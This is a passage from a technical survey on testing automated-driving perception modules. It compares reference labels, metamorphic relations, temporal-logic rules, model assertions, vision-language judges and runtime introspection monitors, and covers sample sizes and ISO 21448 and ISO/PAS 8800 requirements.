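Long recordings are also a problem. If checking time grows with the square of the recording's length, the occlusion rule would take 900 × 46.88 seconds, or nearly 12 hours, on a 6,000-frame drive. Because the rule never refers to anything beyond the next frame, the tester can cut the drive into 30 pieces that share a frame at each cut and get the same verdict in about 23 minutes.

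Crowded scenes are harder to split. On 25 artificial frames, the occlusion rule took 0.06 seconds with 5 objects per frame and 20 seconds with 40. Each doubling of the number of objects multiplied the time by 5.5 to 8.3, close to the factor of 2³ = 8 expected for a rule with three object variables. It is therefore worth dropping objects that the rule doesn't concern.

### Inconsistent labels in KITTI and nuScenes

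Hekmatnejad and colleagues also ran their rules on human labels, as if a perception module had produced them. KITTI's tracking labels record how hidden each object is. A car tagged "largely occluded" should have something in front of it, and the occlusion rule can check this. The rule found inconsistent tags in 17 of the 21 sequences.

The monitor checked one of these sequences, with 390 images, in under two seconds, presumably because the sequence had fewer objects per frame than the DeepDrive recordings. It flagged three frames. In each, a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" in the previous frame to "largely occluded" without support from the other labels.

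The count is of sequences, so it doesn't show how many tags are wrong. Some alarms may concern correct tags, because a wall or a tree can also hide a car and KITTI has no boxes for walls or trees. Wrong tags still matter for testing, since KITTI's detection benchmark leaves out objects tagged as too hidden for the chosen difficulty level. The crowdworkers who relabelled KITTI looked for different errors, namely missing, misplaced and misnamed boxes.

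A second rule concerned cars coming towards the vehicle on the drivable area. If such a car has a label in one frame, it should also have one in the previous frame, farther away. One nuScenes scene violated the rule because a car visible in the camera image had no laser points in the first frame and therefore no label. The missing label may be correct under the benchmark's policy, since nuScenes leaves out objects without a LiDAR or radar return. The gap in the labels is real, but a tester has to know the labelling policy to decide whether it is an error.

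### Checking rules while the car drives

PerceMon, a live monitoring tool by Balakrishnan and colleagues, keeps a queue of recent frames because a live monitor can't start from the final frame. The length of the queue depends on how far into the past and future the rule extends. If a rule needs one second of future frames at 25 frames a second, the verdict on each frame comes 25 frames late.

The class rule from the previous section depends on every later frame in the recording, so a live monitor needs a version that uses only current and past frames. For example, the rule can require every object that was also in the previous frame to have the same class as before. To catch an object that disappears for one frame and returns with a new class, the rule must also check earlier frames.

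Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to the CARLA simulator, the YOLO object detector and the DeepSORT tracker. In one scenario a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset, and in another a partly hidden pedestrian steps into the road. PerceMon checked the rules that objects must not appear suddenly and that an object's box must overlap its previous box by 30%.

| Average number of objects | Sudden appearance, time per frame | Box overlap, time per frame |
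|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

At 25 frames a second, the car has 40 ms for each frame, so even 0.63 ms is a small share. But doubling the number of objects from 5 to 10 should make the time grow fourfold, since the rules have two object variables, and it grew 27-fold for one rule and 39-fold for the other. If each further doubling multiplies the time by 4, the overlap rule would take about 10 ms for 40 objects. If each multiplies it by 27, the rule would take almost half a second. Anyone who plans to run such a monitor in city traffic should first time it on a crowded street. The experiments did not measure how many detector faults the rules caught.

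### Searching recordings for a pattern

*Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* presents STREM, a tool for the pattern searches mentioned in the previous section. Each element of a pattern is a condition on a whole frame. For example, a pattern might match one or more frames in which a pedestrian's box overlaps a car's, then one or more in which a pedestrian's box overlaps no car's, then one or more with an overlap again.

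STREM turns the pattern into an automaton, a set of states connected by transitions, and advances through it one frame at a time. Since one frame can satisfy several conditions at once, the program follows all the active states together. For conditions without operations on regions, the worst-case running time is proportional to the number of frames.

On the Woven Planet dataset, which has over 300,000 images, the pattern above had 336 matches. A search for pedestrians whose boxes overlap a cyclist's, where a detector may confuse the two, found 62 matches. In the speed tests, STREM found more than 20,000 matches in 296 milliseconds. It also ran live in CARLA, where one search found a cyclist who stayed within a metre of the car's front left side for 300 frames.

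The tradeoff for this speed is that a pattern cannot follow one object from frame to frame. The 336 matches may include cases where one pedestrian was hidden, then a second was visible, then a third was hidden. STREM is therefore a poor oracle for detecting changes in an object's identity or class.

### Comparing neighbouring frames and two cameras

Many of these checks don't need a logic. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, searched unlabelled video for objects that a detector had missed, using two cues:

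- **Temporal:** a tracker follows each detected car into the next frame. If no detection there overlaps the tracked box by at least 50%, the detector may have missed the car.
- **Stereo:** a program shifts the detections from the right camera into the left image, using the measured offset between the two views. A shifted box without a matching detection may be a miss in the left image.

An unmatched box may not be a real miss, since the tracker may have drifted or the first detection may have been false. A classifier therefore separates real misses from false alarms using 11 features, such as the box's size, position and overlap with other boxes. For the temporal cue, it also uses the length of the track. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the detectors, the tracker and the classifier only on images from a video game, then tested them on KITTI. The table gives the classifier's average precision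 (AP).

| Detector | Temporal, all suspicions | Temporal, with classifier | Stereo, all suspicions | Stereo, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The "all suspicions" columns show roughly what a simple rule that cars must not vanish would achieve. The rule worked best with RRC, the most accurate detector. In the metamorphic tests, by contrast, a larger share of the alarms were false when the detector was better. Some false alarms in consistency checks come from phantom objects that the detector reports, and a better detector reports fewer of them.

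The two cues mostly found different errors. With RRC on KITTI, the temporal cue reported 1,335 and the stereo cue 1,509, but only 493 were in both sets. On drives through Oxford, the errors clustered by place, and some intersections had roughly twice as many per frame as similar ones. Computing the features and running the classifier takes about 5 ms per frame.

An AP of 0.94 measures how well the classifier ranks the suspicions, not the share of missed cars that the method finds. A car that the detector never reports raises no suspicion. The stereo cue also misses errors that affect both cameras, as Zhou and colleagues objected.

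### Assertions in ordinary code

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote such checks as short Python functions. A model assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, which is zero if it detects no problem. Each of the four below took at most 60 lines of code, including helper functions. To measure precision, the group checked 50 random alarms per assertion by hand to see whether the detector had made an error.

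| Assertion | Raises an alarm when | Alarms with a detector error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and quickly returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | A LiDAR box has no overlapping camera box | 98% |

With 50 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 88% figure is about 76% to 94%. The remaining "flicker" and "appear" alarms came from errors in the code that decided which boxes belonged to the same object. The assertions also caught high-confidence errors, some of them above the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence scores, which a search for uncertain detections would miss. The study did not measure how many errors the assertions missed.

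Assertions depend on the frame rate as much as formal rules do. Kang and colleagues did not use the "flicker" assertion on nuScenes because the dataset has only two labelled frames per second. A car at 10 m/s moves 5 m between labelled frames, more than a typical car's length, so a rule that its box must overlap its previous one would also fail.

The severity scores were improvised, and a reviewer with little time needs the worst cases first. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, replaced them with probabilities. Their tool, Fixy, learns from existing labels how common each box volume and speed is for each class. It then scores a track by averaging the logarithms of these probabilities. In their example, a detector reports a truck in two frames that human labellers missed. The two volumes score 0.37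 and 0.39 and the speed scores 0.21, so the track's score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17.

To find missing labels, Fixy keeps the tracks without any human label and ranks them from most to least plausible. To find detector errors, it ranks the least plausible tracks first.

On the public Lyft dataset, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked alarms were real missing labels. For an ordinary assertion, the figure was 32% with alarms in random order and 39% with alarms sorted by the detector's confidence. The gap was small on the group's internal data, where Fixy reached 76% and the sorted assertion 71%. In one 15-second scene that people had audited completely, Fixy found 18 of 24 missing tracks. It also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that an internal audit had overlooked.

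These percentages are lower than those of 2020 because missing human labels are harder to find than detector errors. Ranking by plausibility can also overlook missing labels, because an unlabelled crane or street sweeper has an unusual volume and would probably end up near the bottom of the list.

### Identifiers, steady errors and thresholds

Most temporal rules rely on the tracker's identifiers. Rewriting them with box overlap, as in the previous section, removes that dependence but makes the formula longer. The formula must store the frame in which it first found the object, retrieve the old box and intersect it with every later candidate. In the table of running times, even replacing a distance with overlaps made the occlusion rule 39% slower on 200 frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that the two versions are not equivalent. The overlap version is a reasonable substitute only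 if the frame rate is high enough for successive boxes to overlap.

The more serious objection is that consistently wrong output passes the checks. Fixy partly addresses this. Kang and colleagues removed everything that the "flicker", "appear" and "multibox" assertions had caught, then looked for further detector errors in five Lyft scenes. Of Fixy's top ten candidates, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% when sampling the detections closest to the confidence cut-off. One error involved a truck whose boxes overlapped from frame to frame, as a smoothness rule requires, but in an unlikely way. A parked van that the detector consistently labels a car would still pass, because its size and speed are plausible for a car.

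Testers usually choose the thresholds by hand. PerceMon's rules use 0.8 and 0.7 for confidence and 30% for overlap, and Balakrishnan and colleagues don't derive these values from a requirement. Testers can derive some thresholds, however. Seen from above, a car 4.5 m long that moves at 30 m/s travels 3 m between frames at 10 frames a second, so a correct box overlaps a third of its previous position. The 30% limit just allows this. At 25 frames a second the overlap should be 73%, and the same limit would accept large jumps in the box's position.

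Confidence limits have no such physical basis. Learning them from data, as Fixy does for volumes and speeds, means the tester doesn't have to choose them, but the learned limits describe what is usual, not what is safe. Limits learned from the detector's own output would accept its usual flicker, whereas Fixy learns from labels.

### Rules whose predicates are learned

Two projects from 2026 evaluate temporal rules from camera images, through a learned network, instead of from the module's object list.

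Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), from *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, is the logic from the previous section that measures distances between image embeddings. In the paper's example, the target images show a robot gripper that isn't holding an object, and the distance threshold is 0.409. The distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the rule "the object is never grasped" fails by only 0.018 in the fourth frame, where the robot does grasp the object. A method described below sets the threshold from example data. In robot navigation and manipulation tasks, ETL's verdicts agreed well with those of monitors that used the true positions of the objects.

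In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) keep predicates with a physical meaning, such as a distance in metres, and train a network to estimate from images how far each rule is from being broken (its margin). If a rule requires a car to have stayed at least 2 m from every pedestrian during the last few seconds, and the car's smallest distance was 2.8 m, the margin is 0.8 m.

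The network's estimate of the margin can be wrong, so the monitor subtracts an allowance. The allowance comes from conformal prediction, which measures the errors on held-out recordings and finds a limit they seldom exceed. If 95% of the overestimates are below 0.5 m, an estimated margin of 0.8 m gives a lower bound of 0.3 m and the rule passes. An estimate of 0.4 m gives −0.1 m, so the monitor can't confirm that the car kept its distance, even if it did.

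The tester can change the rule without retraining the network, as long as the new rule combines the same basic conditions with "and" and "or". Hoxha and colleagues compared two designs. In the first, the network estimates only the current distances, and the monitor builds the history from them. In the second, the network directly estimates the margin of each basic temporal condition. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the first design gave tighter bounds for rules over short periods, but the second gave bounds up to four times tighter over long ones. On recorded Waymo drives, the error rates of both designs stayed within the guaranteed limit.

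Learned predicates change what a formula means. In STPL, "these two boxes overlap" is an exact statement about the object list, even if the list is wrong. In ETL, "always" and "until" remain exact, but a basic statement means only that a particular network places two images close together, so changing the network can change the verdict on the same recording. The ETL paper acknowledges that closeness in the embedding need not match the distinction the rule is meant to draw. A tester can find out how often the two match only by comparing verdicts with the truth, which again requires reference labels.

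Hoxha and colleagues' approach preserves more of the specification's meaning. "At least 2 m" still means 2 m, and the uncertainty is in the measurement, where a tester can quantify it. They criticise ETL for lacking certified bounds. ETL does use conformal prediction, but to set the threshold of a single predicate, while Hoxha and colleagues' bound covers the whole formula.

That bound also depends on calibration recordings that include the true distances and on new drives that resemble those recordings, so a bound from dry summer roads may not hold in snow. The weaker of their two guarantees applies to a randomly chosen moment in a drive. At 95%, the bound could therefore be too optimistic in about 300 frames of a 6,000-frame drive, and those frames might all come from the same encounter with a pedestrian. The stronger guarantee covers all moments of a drive at once, so a tester would want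 it for a safety rule.

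## Choosing and combining the three oracles for one module

Suppose a test car is standing still at dusk while a pedestrian crosses the road 20 m ahead. The car's camera records ten frames a second, and she appears in 60 of them. Her true box is 30 pixels wide and moves 7 pixels per frame. Four detectors process the recording, each with one fault:

- The blind detector never reports her.
- The flickering detector loses her in frames 31 to 33.
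- The wide detector draws every box 20% too wide, at 36 pixels instead of 30.
- The wavering detector calls her a cyclist in 30 of the 60 frames.

A tester applies all three oracles to each detector. People have labelled every frame, and a detection matches a label if the IoU is at least 0.5 and the class is the same. The metamorphic relation requires the detector to find the same objects after a frame is darkened, with the same tolerance. The formal specification covers behaviour over time. It requires that an object away from the image borders not vanish unless something hides it, keep its class, and have a box that overlaps its previous one by at least 30%.

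| Detector | Reference labels | Darkening relation | Time rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 60 missed labels | Pass, because both lists are empty | Pass, because there is no object to check |
| Flickering | 3 missed labels | Alarm only in frames where the detector finds her in one version and not the other | One alarm, when she vanishes after frame 30 |
| Wide | Pass, because the IoU is 30/36 = 0.83 | Pass, because both boxes are equally wide | Pass, because successive boxes overlap by 81% |
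| Wavering | 30 missed labels and 30 false positives | No alarm if darkening leaves the class alone, about 30 if it makes the class random | 1 to 59 alarms, one for each change of class |

Only the labels expose the blind detector, which has the most dangerous fault. The number of alarms is a poor measure of how severe a fault is, since the time rules can raise 59 alarms for the wavering detector and none for the blind one.

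A metamorphic relation exposes a consistent error only if the transformation changes that error. Brightening the image may expose a detector that misses a pedestrian because of her dark coat, but not one that misses her because it was trained on too few examples of people crossing the road.

Mirroring the image might reveal that the detector's boxes are too wide, depending on where it adds the extra 6 pixels. If it splits them evenly between the two sides, mirroring doesn't reveal the error. If it always adds them on the right, the relation requires them on the left of the mirrored box, but the detector again puts them on the right. The expected and actual boxes share 30 of the 42 pixels they span, an IoU of 0.71, so the test fails only if it requires a higher IoU.

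The wide detector passes all three oracles at the usual thresholds, even the reference labels. To find this fault, the tester has to compare the widths of matched boxes, as the size error in nuScenes does. An annotator may be a few pixels off in any single frame, but an average excess width of 6 pixels over many pedestrians is hard to attribute to careless labelling.

### Cost and coverage

| | Reference labels | Metamorphic relations | Time rules |
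|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | People or an offboard labeller, and a labelling policy | Transformations that preserve the right answer, and a second run of the module | Consecutive frames at a high enough rate, usually with track identifiers |
| Human time per further test | About 8 minutes per image | About 2 seconds per changed image, to review alarms | Only the time to review alarms |
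| What a pass supports | The output for this frame is right within the tolerance | This change did not alter the output | The output was consistent in this sequence |
| Typical false alarm | The label is missing or badly placed | The change hid the object, or the tolerance is too tight | The object left the view for a good reason, or the tracker swapped identifiers |
| When to use it | Before release | Before release, or in the car if it has computing power to spare | Before release and while driving |

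The 8 minutes come from the crowd project that relabelled KITTI. The 2 seconds are the six hours of alarm review in the earlier example divided by its 10,000 changed images. A tight tolerance would raise this second figure. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* warns that requiring exactly equal outputs produces many false positives, because boxes drift slightly.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) argues that the main economic advantage of metamorphic testing is that a relation is defined once and can then serve any number of tests. However, someone still has to review the alarms, and their number grows with the number of tests.

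Testers also need to label each recording only once, because they can reuse the labels for every new version of the detector. Labelling 1,000 images takes about 138 hours, or about 7 hours per release if the set is used for 20 releases. Reviewing the alarms from the 10,000 changed images takes about 6 hours for each release, unless a program recognises alarms that people have already judged. However, developers who see the results of 20 releases on the same images will gradually tune the detector to them.

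### Direct comparisons are scarce

Nobody appears to have published a test that applies labels, relations and time rules to one detector on the same recordings. The table of four faults is therefore based on reasoning rather than measurement.

The closest comparison concerns language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared metamorphic relations with labels for the source inputs, and gave each group of related inputs one verdict from the relation and one from the labels.

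| | Relation passes | Relation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Label passes | About 53% | About 11% |
| Label fails | About 26% | About 10% |

The 26% comes from subtracting the other three figures from 100%. The relations missed roughly 26 of every 36 wrong source outputs, or 72%. The paper's explanation is that a wrong source output often leads to a similarly wrong follow-up output. The blind detector passes the relation for the same reason. In the 11%, the source output was right, so the fault is probably in the follow-up output, which had no label. Some of these will be false alarms. The percentages may be quite different for a detector, but the pattern is likely to be similar.

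The closest evidence for perception comes from Ramanagopal and colleagues' search for missed cars, which compared two checks that need no labels, one temporal and one stereo. The two mostly found different errors.

A tester could measure part of the four-fault table with little effort by editing a good detector's object lists, for example by deleting a pedestrian for three frames, and checking the edited lists against the labels and the time rules. This doesn't work for relations, because darkening an image doesn't change an edited list. Testing relations requires a detector that actually has the fault.

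### How many labelled objects an error rate needs

Labels from a random sample give an error rate directly. The violation rate of a metamorphic relation cannot replace that error rate, because it misses every error that stays the same in both outputs. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* describes how to estimate reliability from fleet data by Bayesian inference, but such estimates depend on assumptions about how the sensors' errors are related.

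Suppose the detector must miss fewer than 1% of pedestrians. If its true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding all of n independent pedestrians would be 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.95% for n = 299. A tester who finds no misses among 299 pedestrians can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Other limits p require about 3/p pedestrians. For a limit of 0.1%, the exact number is 2,995.

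A detector that meets the miss-rate limit can easily fail this test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of finding all 299. A larger sample that allows a few misses gives the same 95% confidence and is less likely to fail such a detector.

| Misses allowed | Pedestrians needed | Chance that a detector with a 0.5% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
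| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% |

The tester has to choose the row before the test, because starting with 299 pedestrians and adding more after each miss would give a poor detector several chances to pass.

The International Organization for Standardization uses the same arithmetic for driving distance. In an annex to ISO/PAS 21448, a specification on hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, ISO (2019) gives the stopping rule

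τ = −ln(1 − α)/λ,

where λ is the target rate of incidents, α the confidence and τ the distance to drive without an incident. For one incident per 100,000 km and 95% confidence, τ is about 300,000 km. (The annex describes this as showing a rate "greater than or equal to λ", which must be a slip, since driving without incidents is evidence of a low rate.) It also warns that after an early incident the additional driving may have to exceed τ.

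All of this assumes independent observations, and the frames of one drive are not independent. The 60 frames of the pedestrian show the same person in the same coat and the same light, so a detector that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next. If each pedestrian appears in m frames and misses in those frames have a correlation of ρ, then n frames are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

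independent ones. Five pedestrians with 60 frames each give 300 frames, and a correlation of 0.5 makes them worth about ten. If the detector either finds a person in every frame or never does, they are worth five. Finding all five people shows only that the share of pedestrians it misses is below 45%, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%.

The simplest remedy is to label one randomly chosen frame for each of several hundred pedestrians. The sample should also cover many drives and places, because people on the same street on the same evening appear in similar lighting.

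The tester also has to decide what the miss rate measures. The flickering detector misses the pedestrian in 5% of frames but never loses her for a full second. Counting missed frames and counting only misses that last a full second are both reasonable, but the detector fails a 1% limit under the first measure and passes it under the second.

Label errors can also add to the number of misses. If 1% of the labels mark something that nobody could recognise as a pedestrian, a perfect detector will appear to miss about three of 299. A person should therefore re-examine every miss, which takes a few minutes when there are so few.

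### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so a tester can show it an image with a detector's box and ask whether the box is right. It could in principle find the blind detector's fault, because its input includes the image as well as the object list.

*AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on labels, with a method that would also work on detections. A detector first runs on the labelled images, and a program collects every disagreement between detector and label. The model then receives a crop of the image with the box drawn on it and answers whether the box contains the named class and fits the object well enough. To count successes, the study damaged about 30% of the labels in a KITTI test set. The table shows the share of the damaged labels that each judge recognised among the candidates it received.

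| Judge | Misplaced box | Wrong class | Deleted label | Invented label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 74% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, as released | 14% | 38% | 89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, after training | 90% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

The models without special training were good at checking classes and poor at checking whether a box fits. They would probably flag the wavering detector but often accept the wide one. Training the small Llama model on damaged labels with written explanations closed most of the gap. These models are from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones probably judge boxes better, but a tester would have to measure by how much.

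The method also works with a poor detector. On the nuImages dataset, the group trained the detector on damaged labels, and only 19% of its disagreements with the labels were real label errors. After the trained Llama model filtered these disagreements, 78% of those left were real errors.

On the undamaged KITTI labels, the method flagged 71 labels, and people confirmed that 39 of them (55%) were errors. When the trained judge cleaned the damaged test set, it removed 696 of the 758 damaged labels but also 46 good ones. Vasa and colleagues note that good labels removed this way are often rare or difficult cases, which are the most important ones to keep in a safety test.

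Finding an object that the detector missed is harder because there is no box to ask about. Ghosh (2025), in *Visual Language Model as a Judge for Object Detection in Industrial Diagrams*, randomly removed boxes from the object lists for drawings of pipes and valves and asked models what was missing. When the prompt only highlighted the detected objects in colour, the judge found 32% of the missing ones. When the prompt also included the coordinates of the detected boxes, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 88%, and 74% of its reports were right. Adding the symbols' printed tags raised these figures to 92% and 83%. Street scenes have no printed tags, but a tester can always supply coordinates. As with damaged labels, randomly removed objects are probably easier to find than those a detector really misses.

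Judges also make the same kinds of mistake as detectors. *BetterCheck* (2025) reports that vision-language models in driving both overlook objects and invent them, and concludes that they need safeguards. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, therefore propose qualifying a model against human labels before relying on it. They had two people relabel 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes, then compared three models' object lists with the new labels under fixed rules. The two people agreed perfectly, but each labelled half of the images and then checked the other's half. Their agreement shows only that neither objected to the other's labels, which is weaker evidence than agreement between people who work separately.

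Qualifying a judge of missed objects takes a lot of labelling. To measure a success rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, the tester needs about 250 known misses. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, finding that many takes about 25,000 labelled pedestrians, so testers are tempted to use artificial misses. A judge that has not passed such a test can still help decide which alarms people review first, as long as people also check some of the alarms it dismisses.

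### Watching the detector while the car drives

Introspection means monitoring a perception module at run time to predict its errors. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman's *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* sorts the methods into four families, based on the module's confidence, an estimate of its performance, inconsistencies between sensors or algorithms, or past experience in similar conditions. The time rules of the previous sections belong with the inconsistency checks. After an alert, the car can hand control back to a human driver or, if it has none, manoeuvre to a safe state.

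Some monitors use the detector's internal activations, the intermediate values its network computes. They can raise an alarm even when the object list is empty, so they might catch the blind detector where time rules cannot. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes one for CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector. The monitor computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles of the activations for each channel of two or three network layers. A small network then uses these statistics from four frames to estimate the probability that the detector has missed something in the corridor ahead.

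On nuScenes, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a miss scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is chance. A single-frame version reached 0.686. The detector's confidence did worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so have a higher maximum score.

A score of 0.704 is too low for stopping a car. The test set had 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without.

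| Share of misses caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

At the stricter setting, the monitor is hardly better than raising an alarm in every frame, which would be right 15% of the time. At nuScenes' two labelled frames a second, the monitor would raise about 4,600 false alarms an hour. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a low-overhead supporting signal, not a safety mechanism on its own. It could still help to choose which frames to label, because at the looser setting 27% of the flagged frames contain a miss.

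Camera monitors have scored higher on some data. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines the activations of four network layers and reaches an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91 on KITTI and 0.72 to 0.80 on the larger and more varied BDD100K. A higher AUROC does not guarantee fewer missed errors at a given setting. With the detector DETR on KITTI, this monitor missed 21% of the frames with errors, while an older method missed 6%.

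Two of the false alarms that Keser and Knoll show came from gaps in KITTI's labels, which lacked distant vehicles and a bicycle that the detector had found. Both monitors also learned to recognise misses from labelled frames, 22,507 of them in TRIM's case. They therefore extend the use of labels to more driving but can't replace them, and they may overlook kinds of misses that were absent from the labelled frames.

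### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask of reference data

ISO/PAS 21448 includes non-mandatory guidance on training. It recommends checking the annotations, since people usually make them by hand, and testing the trained system on a separately collected and annotated database. The developer should choose the pass and fail criteria before accepting the trained system.

The same document's example plan for collecting emergency braking data sets aside 5% of the data for fog. A sample of 299 pedestrians in these proportions has about 15 in fog. If the module detects all 15, this shows only that its miss rate in fog is below 18%. Testing a requirement for each weather condition therefore takes a separate sample for each one.

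ISO (2022) replaced the specification with a full standard, ISO 21448. According to a note in its definitions, only a simulation can contain the complete ground truth, because any view of a real scene is incomplete and possibly wrong. This limitation applies to a human annotator's labels as much as to a detector's output.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers the whole life of a dataset, from requirements through verification to maintenance. It also has a clause on measures during operation, and Keser and Knoll cite it as calling for run-time monitoring. According to its introduction, the range of applications and the speed of change make detailed requirements impossible, so each project has to make its own argument that the system is safe.

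*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that ISO/PAS 8800 requires of a dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Splitting neighbouring video frames between the training and test sets breaks independence, and using the same streets in both sets can break it too.

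Their worked example shows why a tester also needs a limit on label errors. It requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, and the check compares the number of annotated images with the total. An image with five pedestrians and one label could pass that check. A more useful requirement would state how many objects may be left unlabelled, measured on a sample that other people have relabelled. That limit should be well below the detector's error limit.

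### A working order

1. Fix the matching rule. Hoss's checklist covers most of the choices, and the example adds two more, a limit on width errors and a definition of when a pedestrian counts as missed. The tester can use the same rule to compare the source and follow-up outputs, so that a "lost pedestrian" means the same in every report.
2. Label a random sample and measure its errors. People should work without the detector's boxes, and a second group should relabel part of the sample without seeing the first labels. The crowd project's timings suggest about 20 hours for 913 pedestrians in single images if every third image shows one.
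3. Run the relations over unlabelled recordings, and over the labelled images too, where the labels show which of two differing outputs is wrong.
4. Run the time rules over whole sequences, and report how often each rule applied as well as how often it failed.
5. Send the alarms to labellers, with those from an introspection monitor if there is one.

A program should first group the alarms by object. The wavering detector might raise 59 alarms from the time rules and 30 from the relation, all about one pedestrian. A labeller needs to see her only once. A vision-language model can then sort the groups by how likely their alarms are to be real. The labeller should label every object in the chosen frames, because a frame chosen for a flickering car may also contain a pedestrian whom no oracle reported.

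The new labels are useful for training and for checking that a repaired fault stays repaired. Abbaspour and colleagues use the term "data flywheel" for the loop in which developers relabel flagged cases, retrain the model and deploy it again. They list Tesla, Aurora and Momenta among the companies that have built one.

The tester must keep these cases out of the random sample. Suppose the sample has 913 pedestrians with 4 misses, a rate of 0.4%, and the alarms add 300 pedestrians with 90 misses. The combined rate is 94 misses among 1,213 pedestrians, or almost 8%, which is inflated by how the alarm cases were selected. Retraining on those cases would then make the combined rate fall steeply, even if the detector were no better on ordinary streets. The random sample also becomes less reliable as developers tune the detector to it, and drawing a new one every few releases takes about 20 hours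 each time.
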